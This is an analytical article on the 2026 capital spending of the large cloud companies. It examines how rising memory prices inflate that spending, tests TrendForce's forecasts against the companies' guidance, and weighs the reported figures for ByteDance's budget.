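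Dearer parts raise capex without adding any computing. Suppose a company plans to buy 1,000 servers at $100,000 each, and $20,000 of that price is memory. If memory prices quadruple and nothing else changes, each server costs $160,000. The company's capex rises from $100 million to $160 million, and it still gets 1,000 servers. If it sticks to its original budget, it gets 625. (These prices are invented.)

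### What the companies said about prices

In April, Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion capital spending outlook for 2026 to higher component prices, a figure TrendForce repeated in its May release. That is 13 percent of the outlook and about a third of the increase from the $118 billion Microsoft spent in 2025. Without the higher prices, Microsoft's spending would rise 40 percent instead of 61 percent.

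Hood said higher prices affected short-lived assets, such as GPUs, more than other assets. If short-lived assets make up two-thirds of Microsoft's full-year capex, they will cost about $127 billion, including up to $25 billion from higher prices. If the price rise is the full $25 billion, the same equipment would have cost about $102 billion at the old prices, so its price rose by roughly 25 percent. Microsoft's capex rose by $9.1 billion from the first quarter to the second, and the company had expected higher component prices to account for about $5 billion of that.

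Microsoft didn't say which earlier prices it was comparing with. If it meant the prices in a budget from early 2026, when memory was already getting more expensive, the full effect of price increases since 2025 would be more than $25 billion.

In April, Meta raised both ends of its forecast range for 2026 capital spending by $10 billion. It attributed the change mainly to higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, to data centre costs for future capacity, so prices presumably explain more than $5 billion of it. The full effect of higher prices on 2026 spending could be larger, because the earlier range may already have allowed for some increases.

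Amazon did not say how much of its increase came from higher prices. In the *AMZN Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Jassy said that the cost of components, particularly memory, had "skyrocketed", and that there was not enough capacity to meet demand. He also said the shortage gave Amazon an advantage, because memory makers were giving priority to their largest customers, and some businesses that couldn't get enough equipment for their own data centres were moving to the cloud faster.

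Alphabet attributed its April increase to the Intersect acquisition and did not mention component prices. But its February range could already have included the rise in component prices since 2025.

If higher prices accounted for 13 percent of spending at all nine companies, as they did at Microsoft, they would add about $109 billion to the $830 billion total. That is a third of the increase over 2025, which is about $331 billion when Microsoft's leases are counted in both years. Without the price effect, spending would grow about 44 percent instead of 66 percent. The share could easily differ between companies. Amazon also spends heavily on warehouses, which contain little memory, while higher prices would have a larger effect on a company buying mostly servers.

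### How fast memory prices rose

Servers use DRAM to hold data while a processor works on it, and NAND flash to store data in solid-state drives (SSDs). High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM stacked in layers and placed next to an AI chip. A cloud company that buys a GPU usually pays for the HBM as part of the chip's price.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), released on 25 August, reported that contract prices for server DRAM, which memory makers negotiate with large customers, rose 64 percent in the second half of 2025. It forecast a further rise of about 270 percent in 2026. Enterprise SSD prices rose about 35 percent in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce expected them to rise another 235 percent in 2026. These increases would make server DRAM about six times as expensive at the end of 2026 as in mid-2025, and enterprise SSDs about four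 and a half times as expensive.

Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) includes TrendForce's quarterly figures for three kinds of DRAM. DDR5 is the standard type in servers, LPDDR5X is a low-power type that some AI servers use, and HBM4 is the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. The last column compounds the midpoints of TrendForce's ranges.

| Contract price, change from previous quarter | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 (estimate) | Q4 2026 (forecast) | Over the year (calculated) |
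|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server DDR5 | +93–98% | +53–58% | +13–18% | +3–8% | about +270% |
| LPDDR5X | +58–85% | +80–85% | +8–13% | 0–5% | about +255% |
| HBM4 | no figure | 0% | 0% | 0% | flat from Q1 |

The 270 percent increase is from the last quarter of 2025 to the last quarter of 2026. A company that buys memory steadily through 2026 pays less on average than the fourth-quarter price, because memory is much cheaper in the first quarter. Its average price for the year would be about three times the late-2025 price, or roughly four times the 2025 average if prices were flat in the first half of 2025.

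The contract price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) held steady through 2026, so the surge in prices came from ordinary server memory and storage. TrendForce expects HBM prices to rise 70 to 140 percent in 2027.

Not every buyer pays these prices. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April that Nvidia was paying much less for DRAM than the cloud companies were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026). Some of the memory in the complete racks that cloud companies buy from Nvidia may therefore have cost less than the contract price. Some long-term agreements signed since the second quarter also cap prices, TrendForce said.

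### Can memory take 47 percent of capex, and then 68?

TrendForce estimated that DRAM and NAND flash together would account for 47 percent of the major cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. In the same release, it forecast that total capex would grow 98 percent in 2026 and another 50 percent in 2027, but it gave no dollar amounts. If capex was $464 billion in 2025, as TrendForce's May forecast implies, it would be about $918 billion in 2026 and $1.38 trillion in 2027. Memory would then cost these companies about $430 billion in 2026 and $940 billion in 2027.

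The forecasts for 2027 are hard to reconcile. If total capex in 2026 is set at 100, it rises to 150 in 2027, while spending on memory rises from 47 to 102. Spending on everything else, including GPUs (apart from their memory), processors, networking, buildings and power, would have to fall from 53 to 48, or about 9 percent. But TrendForce expects world AI server shipments to grow by nearly 36 percent in 2027, and it warned in its memory release that higher memory prices would give Nvidia more reason to raise its own prices.

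In May, TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) forecast worldwide memory sales of $889.3 billion in 2026 and more than $1.28 trillion in 2027. Gartner (2026) forecast $837.3 billion for 2026 and $1.0755 trillion for 2027, one day before TrendForce published its memory shares.

TrendForce's October forecast for servers was about $639 billion in 2026, including about $479 billion for AI servers, according to 金融界's *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元 明年续增60%* (2026), a report on a Chinese finance site. For 2027, TrendForce forecast almost $920 billion for AI servers, about 81 percent of the total, which implies about $1.14 trillion for all servers. *Servers Market Insights* (2026), from the research firm IDC, lists $702 billion for 2026 in its table but $685 billion in its text, and about $1.02 trillion for 2027.

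The table compares the companies' implied memory spending with these world totals. The percentages are calculated for this comparison, using the higher of IDC's two figures for 2026.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory spending implied by TrendForce's shares | $430 billion | $940 billion |
| Compared with all memory sold, TrendForce | 49% | up to 73% |
| Compared with all memory sold, Gartner | 52% | 87% |
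| Compared with all servers sold, TrendForce | 68% | 82% |
| Compared with all servers sold, IDC | 62% | 92% |

The companies could conceivably buy half of the world's memory by value in 2026. TrendForce expects HBM and server memory modules to account for 51 percent of all DRAM bits, and HBM costs much more per bit than ordinary DRAM. But other buyers also purchase these products. For 2027, Gartner's total would leave only 13 percent of the market for all phones, PCs, cars and other data centres.

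The server comparison is harder to explain, even for 2026. If the nine companies bought every server in the world, memory would equal 68 percent of the servers' total value. If they bought three-quarters by value, memory would equal 90 percent of what they paid. That would leave only 10 percent for everything else, including GPUs, which are normally the most expensive part of an AI server.

The companies' own accounts don't fit a 68 percent memory share of capex in 2027 either. Servers and other short-lived equipment took no more than about two-thirds of capex at Microsoft and Alphabet in early 2026. If that proportion held, memory would cost more than all of the servers that contain it. The servers' share would rise as memory became more expensive, but the companies would still have to pay for the other server components and data center space.

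Microsoft's $25 billion also points to a share below 47 percent. If all of it came from memory and storage at four times their 2025 prices, Microsoft would be paying about $33 billion for parts that used to cost $8 billion. The $33 billion is 18 percent of its $190 billion, and reaching 47 percent would take another $56 billion of HBM. This is only a rough check, because if Microsoft's prices rose less than fourfold, it could be buying more memory with the same $25 billion price effect.

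In April, SemiAnalysis estimated that memory would make up about 30 percent of the hyperscalers' capex in 2026, up from about 8 percent in 2023 and 2024, Tom's Hardware reported. Thirty percent of $918 billion is about $275 billion, or 43 percent of TrendForce's value for all servers, which is still a large share but leaves room for the other parts. Some of the gap between 30 and 47 percent may come from prices, since SemiAnalysis expected DRAM prices only to "more than double" in 2026.

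TrendForce did not publish a method for its shares. The August release doesn't list the companies it covers, and it doesn't explain whether the HBM in a GPU counts at the price Nvidia paid for it or at some higher value. There are a few ways the figures might fit together:

- TrendForce may have divided server memory sold to all buyers by the capex of only the largest ones. This would explain why the result is so high, and it seems the most likely.
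- The server totals may leave out some memory that cloud companies buy directly and supply to the manufacturer. But TrendForce attributed rising AI server prices partly to memory, so its totals must include at least some of it.
- The companies may be buying memory for servers that will ship later. This could explain part of the gap in one year, but they would need to build enormous stocks to explain all of it.

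None of these explains how spending on everything else could fall in 2027 while shipments rise. TrendForce's May forecast for the memory market may also be too low, since the firm had just raised its 2026 figure from $551.6 billion and memory prices kept rising afterwards. A larger memory market would make the companies' share more plausible, but it wouldn't help explain the server totals, which date from October.

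The 68 percent also depends heavily on HBM. Memory spending would have to rise about 117 percent in 2027, while TrendForce expects the supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow only 27 percent in bits. If the companies' purchases grew in line with supply, the average price per bit would have to rise about 70 percent. NAND flash is unlikely to contribute much, because TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) forecast that NAND supply would ease. The companies could also respond by fitting less memory in each server, as TrendForce suggested.

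For these reasons, the 47 percent is best treated as a sign that memory became a very large cost in 2026, and the 68 percent is a poor basis for estimating what the companies will buy in 2027.

### Spending has risen much faster than shipments

TrendForce's forecast for AI server shipments has changed much less than its forecast for capital spending. In October 2025, TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) predicted that shipments would grow more than 20 percent in 2026. The firm later raised its forecast to 28 percent (I-Connect007, *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026*) and then to nearly 31 percent (TrendForce, *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026*, 2026). By October 2026 it expected 32.2 percent.

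The August release forecast that capex would grow by about 90 percent. Dividing 1.90 by 1.31, the growth factor for AI server shipments, gives 1.45, so capex per AI server shipped would rise by roughly 45 percent. The same calculation gives 40 percent with the May forecast and 56 percent with October's. Including Microsoft's leases in the 2025 base lowers the August figure to about 36 percent.

Capital spending per server shipped is a poor measure of price increases. Part of the rise comes from more powerful machines, because a new AI server may have more or faster chips than the one it replaces but still count as one shipment. Capital spending also includes land and buildings, often paid for well before any servers arrive.

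The two growth rates also cover different buyers, since the capex is for nine companies and the shipments are worldwide, including those to Tesla, CoreWeave and government projects. If shipments to the nine companies grew by 50 percent instead of 31, the companies' capex per server would rise by about 27 percent.

IDC's figures avoid some of these problems because they cover revenue and shipments for the same servers. IDC expects server revenue to grow 54 percent in 2026 and shipments about 12 percent, so average revenue per server would rise about 38 percent. It attributes most of the revenue growth to better-equipped servers and higher component costs, but doesn't separate their effects.

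A shift towards AI servers also raises IDC's average even if no price changes. In its October 2025 forecast, TrendForce expected AI servers to make up 17 percent of all servers shipped in 2026. Its later forecast puts them at about 75 percent of the value. Together, these figures imply that an AI server costs about 15 times as much as an ordinary one, so a small change in the mix has a large effect on the average.

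金融界 reported that TrendForce expects the total value of AI servers to rise by more than 90 percent in 2027 and shipments by nearly 36 percent. The average AI server would therefore cost about 41 percent more. TrendForce attributed the higher prices of new racks to shortages and rising costs of key components, above all memory. But these racks are a new generation, so some of the extra money should buy more computing power.

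### Paying suppliers in advance

In October, TrendForce raised its forecast for capex growth in 2027 from 50 percent to 60 percent because it expected complete servers to cost more, shortages were pushing up component prices, and some component suppliers were asking for prepayments to guarantee supply.

A prepayment moves spending to an earlier year. Suppose a company orders $1 billion of memory for delivery in 2028 and pays $300 million of the price in 2027. Its cash spending is $300 million higher in 2027 and $300 million lower in 2028 than if it had paid on delivery. It gets no more memory by prepaying, though it may avoid running short.

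Ten percentage points of growth on TrendForce's October total for 2026 equal about $96 billion. TrendForce didn't say how much of this came from prepayments and how much from higher prices. The split matters for later years because only prepayments reduce later bills.

When Microsoft prepays for equipment, its cash measure would normally rise at once, but its capex would not rise until the equipment arrives. In the first quarter of 2026, the cash measure was $3.7 billion higher than capex excluding finance leases. Microsoft attributed the difference to the timing of deliveries and payments. Prepayments could cause such a gap, but so could payments made that quarter for equipment that arrived in 2025.

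TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (April 2026) reported that large buyers were securing DRAM supplies years ahead, but buyers in such deals spend cash earlier only if the supplier asks for a deposit.

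## How has the forecast changed, and has spending borne it out?

TrendForce's forecast for 2026 rose from $520 billion in October 2025 to $957 billion a year later. If the nine companies keep to the plans they gave in late October, they will spend roughly $885 billion in 2026, about 7 percent more than the $830 billion TrendForce forecast in May and 8 percent less than the $957 billion it forecast in October.

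### Seven forecasts in a year

| Date of forecast | Companies | Capex in 2026 | Growth over 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2025 | 8 | over $520 billion | 24% |
| 6 November 2025 | 8 | over $600 billion | 40% |
| 25 February 2026 | 8 | over $710 billion | about 61% |
| 6 May 2026 | 9 | about $830 billion | 79% |
| 3 August 2026 | 9 | over $886.7 billion | about 90% |
| 25 August 2026 | not stated | not stated | 98% |
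| 14 October 2026 | 9 | over $957 billion | 106% |

TrendForce made four of its six forecast changes soon after the large US companies reported their quarterly results. It published the first forecast in October 2025, just before one of these rounds of results. It expected cloud companies to buy more of Nvidia's complete racks in 2026, but total spending to grow much more slowly than in 2025.

Three weeks later TrendForce raised its forecast by $80 billion. Its *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025) linked the increase to the companies' latest results and investment outlooks. Google had raised its 2025 spending plan to $91–93 billion, Meta to $70–72 billion and Amazon to $125 billion. These plans were for 2025, so TrendForce still had to estimate the companies' 2026 spending itself.

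By February, TrendForce had company figures to use, because Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had all published guidance for 2026. The May forecast followed another round of increases.

The companies raised their spending plans again in July. Alphabet went first, on 22 July, and its share price fell, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). TrendForce published its next forecast on 3 August. It cited stronger demand for Nvidia's racks and new chips that Google and Amazon were about to produce in larger numbers, but didn't mention the companies' guidance.

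The last two changes don't fit the pattern. The 98 percent growth rate of 25 August comes from TrendForce's memory research, and TrendForce attributed it partly to higher memory prices. The October forecast came out two weeks before the largest companies reported.

### A prediction or a running tally?

Comparing TrendForce's totals with the guidance of the four largest spenders helps show how closely TrendForce follows the companies. Fitzgerald (2026) collected that guidance for January, July and October in *Follow the CAPEX*. The table uses the midpoints of the companies' ranges, in billions of dollars, and adds the May outlooks. The January figure includes Fitzgerald's estimate of at least $140 billion for Microsoft, which had given no number.

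| Round of results | Guidance of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta | Nearest TrendForce total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2026 | about 645 | 710 (without ByteDance) | 65 |
| April–May | 710 | 830 | 120 |
| July–August | 733 | 887 | 154 |
| October | 730 | 957 | 227 |

The difference has to cover spending by Oracle and the Chinese companies. It grew in May partly because TrendForce added ByteDance and partly because TrendForce's estimate of Amazon's spending was $30 billion above the company's guidance.

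The August total of $886.7 billion is close to the sum of published plans. The four companies' guidance came to about $733 billion, and Oracle's spending for calendar 2026 works out at roughly $64 billion. Together that is $797 billion, or 90 percent of the total. TrendForce put the five US companies' share at "nearly 90%". The Oracle figure is rough, but an error of $10 billion would change the share by only about one percentage point.

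About $90 billion is left for ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. TrendForce expected their combined spending to rise by more than 80 percent in 2026, which implies that they spent about $50 billion in 2025, the same amount implied by the May forecast. So in August, at least, TrendForce's forecast for the US companies added almost nothing to what they had already announced.

In October, however, TrendForce added $70 billion to its total, although the four largest US companies had not changed their guidance since July. When they updated it two weeks later, the midpoint fell slightly. TrendForce must have raised its estimates for the Chinese companies or Oracle, or expected the four US companies to spend more than they had announced. If the whole increase came from the four Chinese companies, they would spend about $160 billion, more than three times as much as in 2025. If it all came from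 the four US companies, they would exceed their guidance by about 10 percent.

The October forecast is therefore a real prediction that could turn out wrong. TrendForce has made a few others. In November 2025, before Meta had published a range for 2026, TrendForce expected it to spend $118 billion that year. Meta's first range, $115–135 billion, included that amount, but by October 2026 the midpoint of Meta's range had reached $140 billion.

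TrendForce's May figure for Amazon also looks better now, because Amazon raised its guidance from $200 billion to $220 billion in July. The increase makes it more likely that TrendForce had heard from suppliers about larger orders, and less likely that the figure was a mistake. However, TrendForce's growth rate for Amazon still fits $200 billion better.

TrendForce's forecasts were much less accurate before the companies announced their plans. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had spent about $515 billion by the end of September 2026, almost as much as TrendForce had first expected eight companies to spend in the whole year. Amazon's plan for 2026 surprised other analysts too.

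Forecasts made late in a year are more accurate. TrendForce's October 2025 figure for that year's spending was about 5 percent below the amount implied by its forecast the following February. TrendForce closed about half of that gap in November, when it raised its estimate of 2025 growth from 61 to 65 percent.

Companies that make cooling systems or power supplies can still use TrendForce's total to see roughly how much their largest customers plan to spend, including Oracle and the Chinese companies. The total is of little use for predicting a change, such as a spending cut by Alphabet, because TrendForce has mostly revised it after the companies revised their own figures.

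TrendForce's supplier research could be more useful than its spending total, but the free releases don't separate that research from the cloud companies' own figures, so outsiders can't tell how good it is.

### What the companies had spent by September

Fitzgerald counted more than $210 billion of capital spending by the four largest companies in the third quarter of 2026, up 22 percent from the second quarter and 84 percent from a year earlier. Their total for the first nine months was over $515 billion.

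Alphabet's spending rose from $35.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $44.9 billion in the second and $51.4 billion in the third, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). These amounts add up to $132 billion. Microsoft spent about $118 billion over the same nine months, including finance leases. The table compares these amounts with the companies' October guidance, in billions of dollars. The figure for Amazon and Meta is less certain than the others because it is the remainder of Fitzgerald's total.

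| | Spent, January–September | Guidance for 2026 | Left for the fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 132 | 195–205 | 63–73 |
| Microsoft | 118 | 170 | 52 |
| Amazon and Meta | about 265 | 355–365 | 90–100 |
| All four | about 515 | 720–740 | 205–225 |

The four companies are much closer to their plans than they were in the spring. To meet their guidance, they need to spend about as much in the fourth quarter as in the third.

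Alphabet needs the largest increase. It would have to raise its quarterly spending by at least $11.7 billion to reach the bottom of its range, but its largest quarter-to-quarter increase in the past year was $9.3 billion. Microsoft needs a smaller increase, and it had already lowered its outlook by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity.

Amazon and Meta, by contrast, spent about $113 billion together in the third quarter, so to meet their guidance they would have to spend 12 to 21 percent less in the fourth. Companies that are building this quickly rarely slow down so abruptly. Either their guidance is cautious, or Fitzgerald's total includes some spending that their guidance excludes. If the two companies spent as much as in the third quarter, and Alphabet and Microsoft met their guidance, the four would spend around $750 billion for the year.

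### What the fourth quarter would need to be

No matching nine-month total exists for all nine companies, because Oracle's quarters don't line up with calendar quarters and ByteDance publishes no accounts. The calculation below therefore assumes that in 2026 Oracle spends $64 billion and the Chinese companies together spend $90 billion, spread evenly through the year. These amounts fit TrendForce's August forecast. On these assumptions, the nine companies had spent about $630 billion by the end of September.

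| Total for 2026 | Fourth quarter, all nine | Fourth quarter, four largest | Change from third quarter, four largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $830 billion (May forecast) | $200 billion | $161 billion | –23% |
| $884 billion (midpoint of October guidance) | $254 billion | $215 billion | +2% |
| $957 billion (October forecast) | $327 billion | $288 billion | +37% |

The nine companies will almost certainly spend more than $830 billion. The total would still reach that figure if the four largest cut their spending by nearly 25% in the last three months of the year. Even if the Chinese companies spent no more in 2026 than the roughly $50 billion they spent in 2025, the four would need to spend only about $201 billion in those three months, a little less than in the third quarter.

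Reaching $957 billion is much harder. The four companies would have to spend $63–83 billion more in the fourth quarter than their guidance allows, and they gave that guidance with only two months of the year left. Even if the Chinese companies spent $120 billion instead of $90 billion, the four would still have to spend $258 billion in the fourth quarter, 23 percent more than in the third.

Spending in 2025 gives some idea of how far companies stray from their autumn guidance. Amazon forecast $125 billion and spent $128–132 billion, depending on the measure. Alphabet forecast $91–93 billion and spent $91.4 billion. These differences are small compared with the 10 percent by which the four largest companies would have to exceed their guidance if they supplied the extra money in the October forecast.

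A total between $875 billion and $905 billion looks most likely. The lower figure is roughly the sum of the low ends of the companies' ranges, and the upper figure depends on Amazon and Meta not slowing down. The biggest risk to this estimate is Chinese spending, since nobody outside ByteDance knows exactly how much the company is spending.

Without Microsoft's accounting change, the company's spending outlook would be about $15 billion higher, and the nine companies would be on track to spend about $900 billion, 8 percent above TrendForce's May forecast.

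If Microsoft's leases are included in both years, $900 billion would be about 80 percent more than the nine companies spent in 2025, almost exactly the growth rate TrendForce published in May. TrendForce's figures for both years were too low by about the same proportion, so the errors had little effect on the growth rate.

### The forecast for 2027

TrendForce first published a total for 2027 in August, when it expected the nine companies to spend about $1.3 trillion, nearly 50 percent more than in 2026. 金融界's *集邦上修2026年全球九大云端服务供应商AI服务器出货量年增率预期至近31%* (2026) gives the figures as $1.32 trillion and 49 percent. In October TrendForce raised its forecast to more than $1.5 trillion, with growth of 60 percent. 东方财富网's *TrendForce：九大云服务供应商 2027 年资本支出总额有望突破 1.5 万亿美元* (2026) gives the new total as $1.531 trillion.

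The total rose by about $210 billion in ten weeks. Half of the increase comes from the larger 2026 forecast, whose extra $70 billion grows to about $105 billion at the old growth rate. The other half comes from the higher growth rate. TrendForce based that rate, 金融界 reported, on rising prices and prepayments to suppliers, neither of which adds any machines.

The 2027 total also depends on a 2026 figure that is probably too high. If the nine companies spend $884 billion in 2026, growth of 60 percent in 2027 would take them to about $1.41 trillion, and they would need 73 percent to reach $1.531 trillion.

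That is less far-fetched than it sounds, because spending will be much higher at the end of 2026 than it was at the start. If the nine companies' spending rose by about 17 percent every quarter from about $254 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, it would total $1.531 trillion in 2027. Spending by the four largest rose 22 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026. But the nine would have to keep up nearly that pace for a year, and they would be spending about $480 billion in the last quarter of 2027.

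Money could become a constraint before then. Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was 121 percent of the cash its operations brought in, Rijo reported. Its free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row. The company borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes, raised another $12.4 billion by selling new shares, and bought back no stock.

Part of that shortfall may be temporary. Changes in items such as unpaid customer bills, taxes and inventory reduced Alphabet's operating cash flow by $17.4 billion during the quarter. Without them, operations would have brought in about $59.7 billion, enough to cover the quarter's $51.4 billion of capital spending but not the $63–73 billion Alphabet plans for the fourth quarter. If capital spending grows by close to 60 percent in 2027 and operating cash flow doesn't rise as fast, Alphabet will probably have to keep borrowing or selling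 shares.

### How other organisations' totals compare

Other published totals for 2026 range from about $720 billion to more than $1 trillion, mostly because they differ in what they include.

Fitzgerald put the year's spending at $720–740 billion by adding up the guidance of only four companies. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range for the same four, but it uses the same announcements, so it isn't an independent check. Adding Oracle and the Chinese companies brings the range to about $875–895 billion, close to TrendForce's August forecast.

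In June, Dell'Oro raised its forecast for worldwide data centre capex to more than $1 trillion, IEEE ComSoc reported. The forecast covers many more buyers than TrendForce's total because it includes the ten largest cloud companies, smaller cloud providers, telecoms companies and other businesses that run their own data centres. But it covers less of each company's spending, because it leaves out assets such as Amazon's warehouses.

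TrendForce's May forecast is the fair one to compare with Dell'Oro's figure, because it was current when Dell'Oro published. Subtracting the roughly $46 billion that Amazon spends outside AWS leaves at most $784 billion of data centre spending by the nine companies. Everyone else would then account for at least $216 billion, which seems reasonable for a group that includes CoreWeave, Tesla, telecoms companies, banks and governments.

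If Dell'Oro's total is just above $1 trillion, subtracting TrendForce's October forecast leaves only about $90 billion for all other buyers. This doesn't show that either firm is wrong, because "more than $1 trillion" has no upper limit and Dell'Oro made its forecast four months earlier, before the companies' July increases.

Dell'Oro also expected spending to grow faster in the second half of the year, as Nvidia's new Rubin systems arrived and the cloud companies replaced their own chips with newer ones. Third-quarter growth is consistent with that. The four largest US companies' data centre capex grew by 78 percent in the first quarter, according to Dell'Oro, and their total capex grew by 84 percent in the third, according to Fitzgerald. The two measures differ, so the acceleration may be smaller or larger than it appears. Dell'Oro warned that some customers may have bought early to avoid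 expected price increases, in which case part of the 2026 spending would replace spending in later years.

IDC's forecast of about $700 billion for servers worldwide is another rough check. If servers take 60 percent of the nine companies' capex, as they did of Alphabet's technical infrastructure spending early in the year, a total of $884 billion would include about $530 billion of servers, or three-quarters of IDC's world market. With TrendForce's $957 billion, the share would be 82 percent. Both shares are possible, but the second would leave little of the market for the smaller cloud companies and government projects that TrendForce itself describes as keen buyers.

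Alphabet's capex excludes some AI hardware. The company now sells complete TPU systems, and equipment made for sale counts as inventory. Its inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026. Rijo noted that Alphabet didn't explain the increase, but TPU systems waiting for delivery could account for much of it. What a customer pays for such a system normally counts as that customer's capex. It would then appear in Dell'Oro's worldwide figure, but in TrendForce's only if the buyer is one of the other eight companies.

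## What has ByteDance reportedly planned to spend?

In December 2025, press reports said ByteDance had a preliminary plan for 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) of capital spending in 2026. The reported figure rose to more than 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) on 9 May 2026, then to as much as $70 billion on 27 May, an amount the company was still discussing. As of late November 2026, it was unclear whether ByteDance had adopted the $70 billion figure or how much it had spent.

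### Why the figures are weaker evidence than the other companies'

ByteDance is a private company and doesn't publish accounts or financial forecasts, or hold earnings calls. Amazon issued its $200 billion forecast itself, and anyone could check it against the company's quarterly cash flow statements. ByteDance's figures come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, and readers can't tell whether those people had seen an approved budget, an early draft or one department's request.

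Such reports have been wrong before. In January 2025 the Financial Times, citing two people, reported that ByteDance planned to invest more than $12 billion in AI infrastructure that year. A company representative told the Chinese business news service Yicai that the reported budget was incorrect, according to Lv's *ByteDance Denies TikTok Owner Plans to Invest USD12 Billion in AI Infrastructure*. The same month, Mo and Goh of Reuters reported planned capital spending of 150 billion yuan, or about $20.6 billion at the exchange rate they used, in *ByteDance plans 150 billion yuan capex in 2025 mostly on AI*. The Financial Times later also put 2025 spending at about 150 billion yuan. ByteDance's denial was therefore probably accurate, but the actual budget seems to have been larger than the one it denied.

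### The three reported budgets

The Financial Times reported the 160 billion yuan plan on 22 December 2025. Shah (2025) noted in *ByteDance plans to spend $23 billion towards AI infrastructure in 2026* that Reuters could not immediately verify it. The plan was only about 7 percent above the 150 billion yuan that the newspaper gave for 2025. ByteDance expected to spend about 85 billion yuan of it on AI processors, according to Pandaily's summary of the report, *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* (2025). The newspaper's sources said that ByteDance could spend significantly more if it gained access to more advanced chips. The company may therefore have based the 160 billion yuan partly on what it expected to be able to buy.

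On 9 May 2026, the South China Morning Post published *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026), which cited two people who said ByteDance had raised its planned spending to more than 200 billion yuan. The two people compared this with the preliminary figure of 160 billion yuan, which suggests that the Financial Times had described a real proposal.

Eighteen days later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that the company was "considering" a large increase and "discussing" spending as much as $70 billion that year. At the exchange rate then, $70 billion was about 474 billion yuan, well over twice the amount the South China Morning Post had reported.

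The two May reports don't strictly contradict each other, because "more than 200 billion yuan" is a minimum and "as much as $70 billion" is a maximum. A final budget of $50 billion would fit both. Their sources may also have been describing different stages of the same discussion, with 200 billion yuan already in the budget and $70 billion a proposal to spend much more. A little of the gap could come from a difference in scope, since the South China Morning Post compared its figure with an earlier AI budget, while Bloomberg described capital spending in general. But AI already made up most of ByteDance's capital spending, so scope alone is unlikely to explain a $40 billion difference.

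### How "considering" became "committed"

Other outlets soon made the $70 billion sound more certain. Asia Tech Review's newsletter *ByteDance hikes its AI spending to $70 billion in 2026* said ByteDance had "committed" to spending "more than $70 billion", although the figure had first been reported as a possible maximum. The newsletter's next paragraph said only that ByteDance "could spend" 400–500 billion yuan ($59–74 billion), a range it attributed to Bloomberg. The "more than $70 billion" may have come from the top of that range.

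The headline of DIGITIMES's *ByteDance's chip ambition grows with US$70 billion capex plan* calls the $70 billion a plan, but the article says the company was considering an increase. Simonetta, in *ByteDance ready to invest USD 70 billion in data centres and AI*, spread the money over 2026 and 2027, which would average $35 billion a year, not far above the South China Morning Post's minimum. Bloomberg's article specifies that the $70 billion was for 2026 alone.

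The same thing had happened to the December report. SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025) said ByteDance had "revealed plans", although the information came from two unnamed people. The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026* attributed the 85 billion yuan chip budget to ByteDance itself.

The many articles that repeat the $70 billion figure all trace back to one Bloomberg report, so they don't independently confirm it. Rallies' *ByteDance Proposes $70 B AI Capex, Amplifying Competition with Microsoft*, a short summary on an investment site, adds that the figures were preliminary and that ByteDance would review them every quarter. That detail is plausible, but it needs a better source.

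### Why the dollar amounts differ

The Financial Times and the South China Morning Post gave their figures in yuan, and outlets used different exchange rates to convert them to dollars. For 160 billion yuan, Shah gave $22.74 billion, SiliconANGLE $23.1 billion, and Chang and Hsiao, in *ByteDance reportedly to increase 2026 capex with major focus on AI chips*, $22.70 billion. For 200 billion yuan, the South China Morning Post gave $30 billion and TechNode $28 billion.

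The yuan was also rising against the dollar. Reuters used a rate of 7.27 yuan to the dollar in January 2025 and 7.04 in December. Asia Tech Review's conversions imply a rate of about 6.77 in late May 2026. TechNode probably used an outdated rate, since its $28 billion figure implies 7.14.

The last column below converts every figure at 6.77 yuan to the dollar so that the budgets can be compared. The converted amounts are calculated here and do not come from the reports.

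| Reported budget | Yuan | Dollars, as published | Dollars at one rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 2025, reported January 2025 | 150 billion | about 20.6 billion, at Reuters' rate | 22.2 billion |
| For 2026, reported December 2025 | 160 billion | 22.5–23.1 billion | 23.6 billion |
| For 2026, reported 9 May 2026 | more than 200 billion | 28–30 billion | more than 29.5 billion |
| For 2026, reported 27 May 2026 | 400–500 billion | up to 70 billion, or 59–74 billion | 59–74 billion |

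Exchange rates can also distort growth figures. An increase from 150 billion to 200 billion yuan is 33 percent, but converting the first amount to dollars at the January 2025 rate and the second at the May 2026 rate raises the increase to 43 percent. Part of that extra growth is real for a company buying foreign chips priced in dollars, because it can buy more of them with the same amount of yuan. The change in exchange rate doesn't affect what ByteDance pays for Chinese chips or construction in China.

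### What TrendForce could have known

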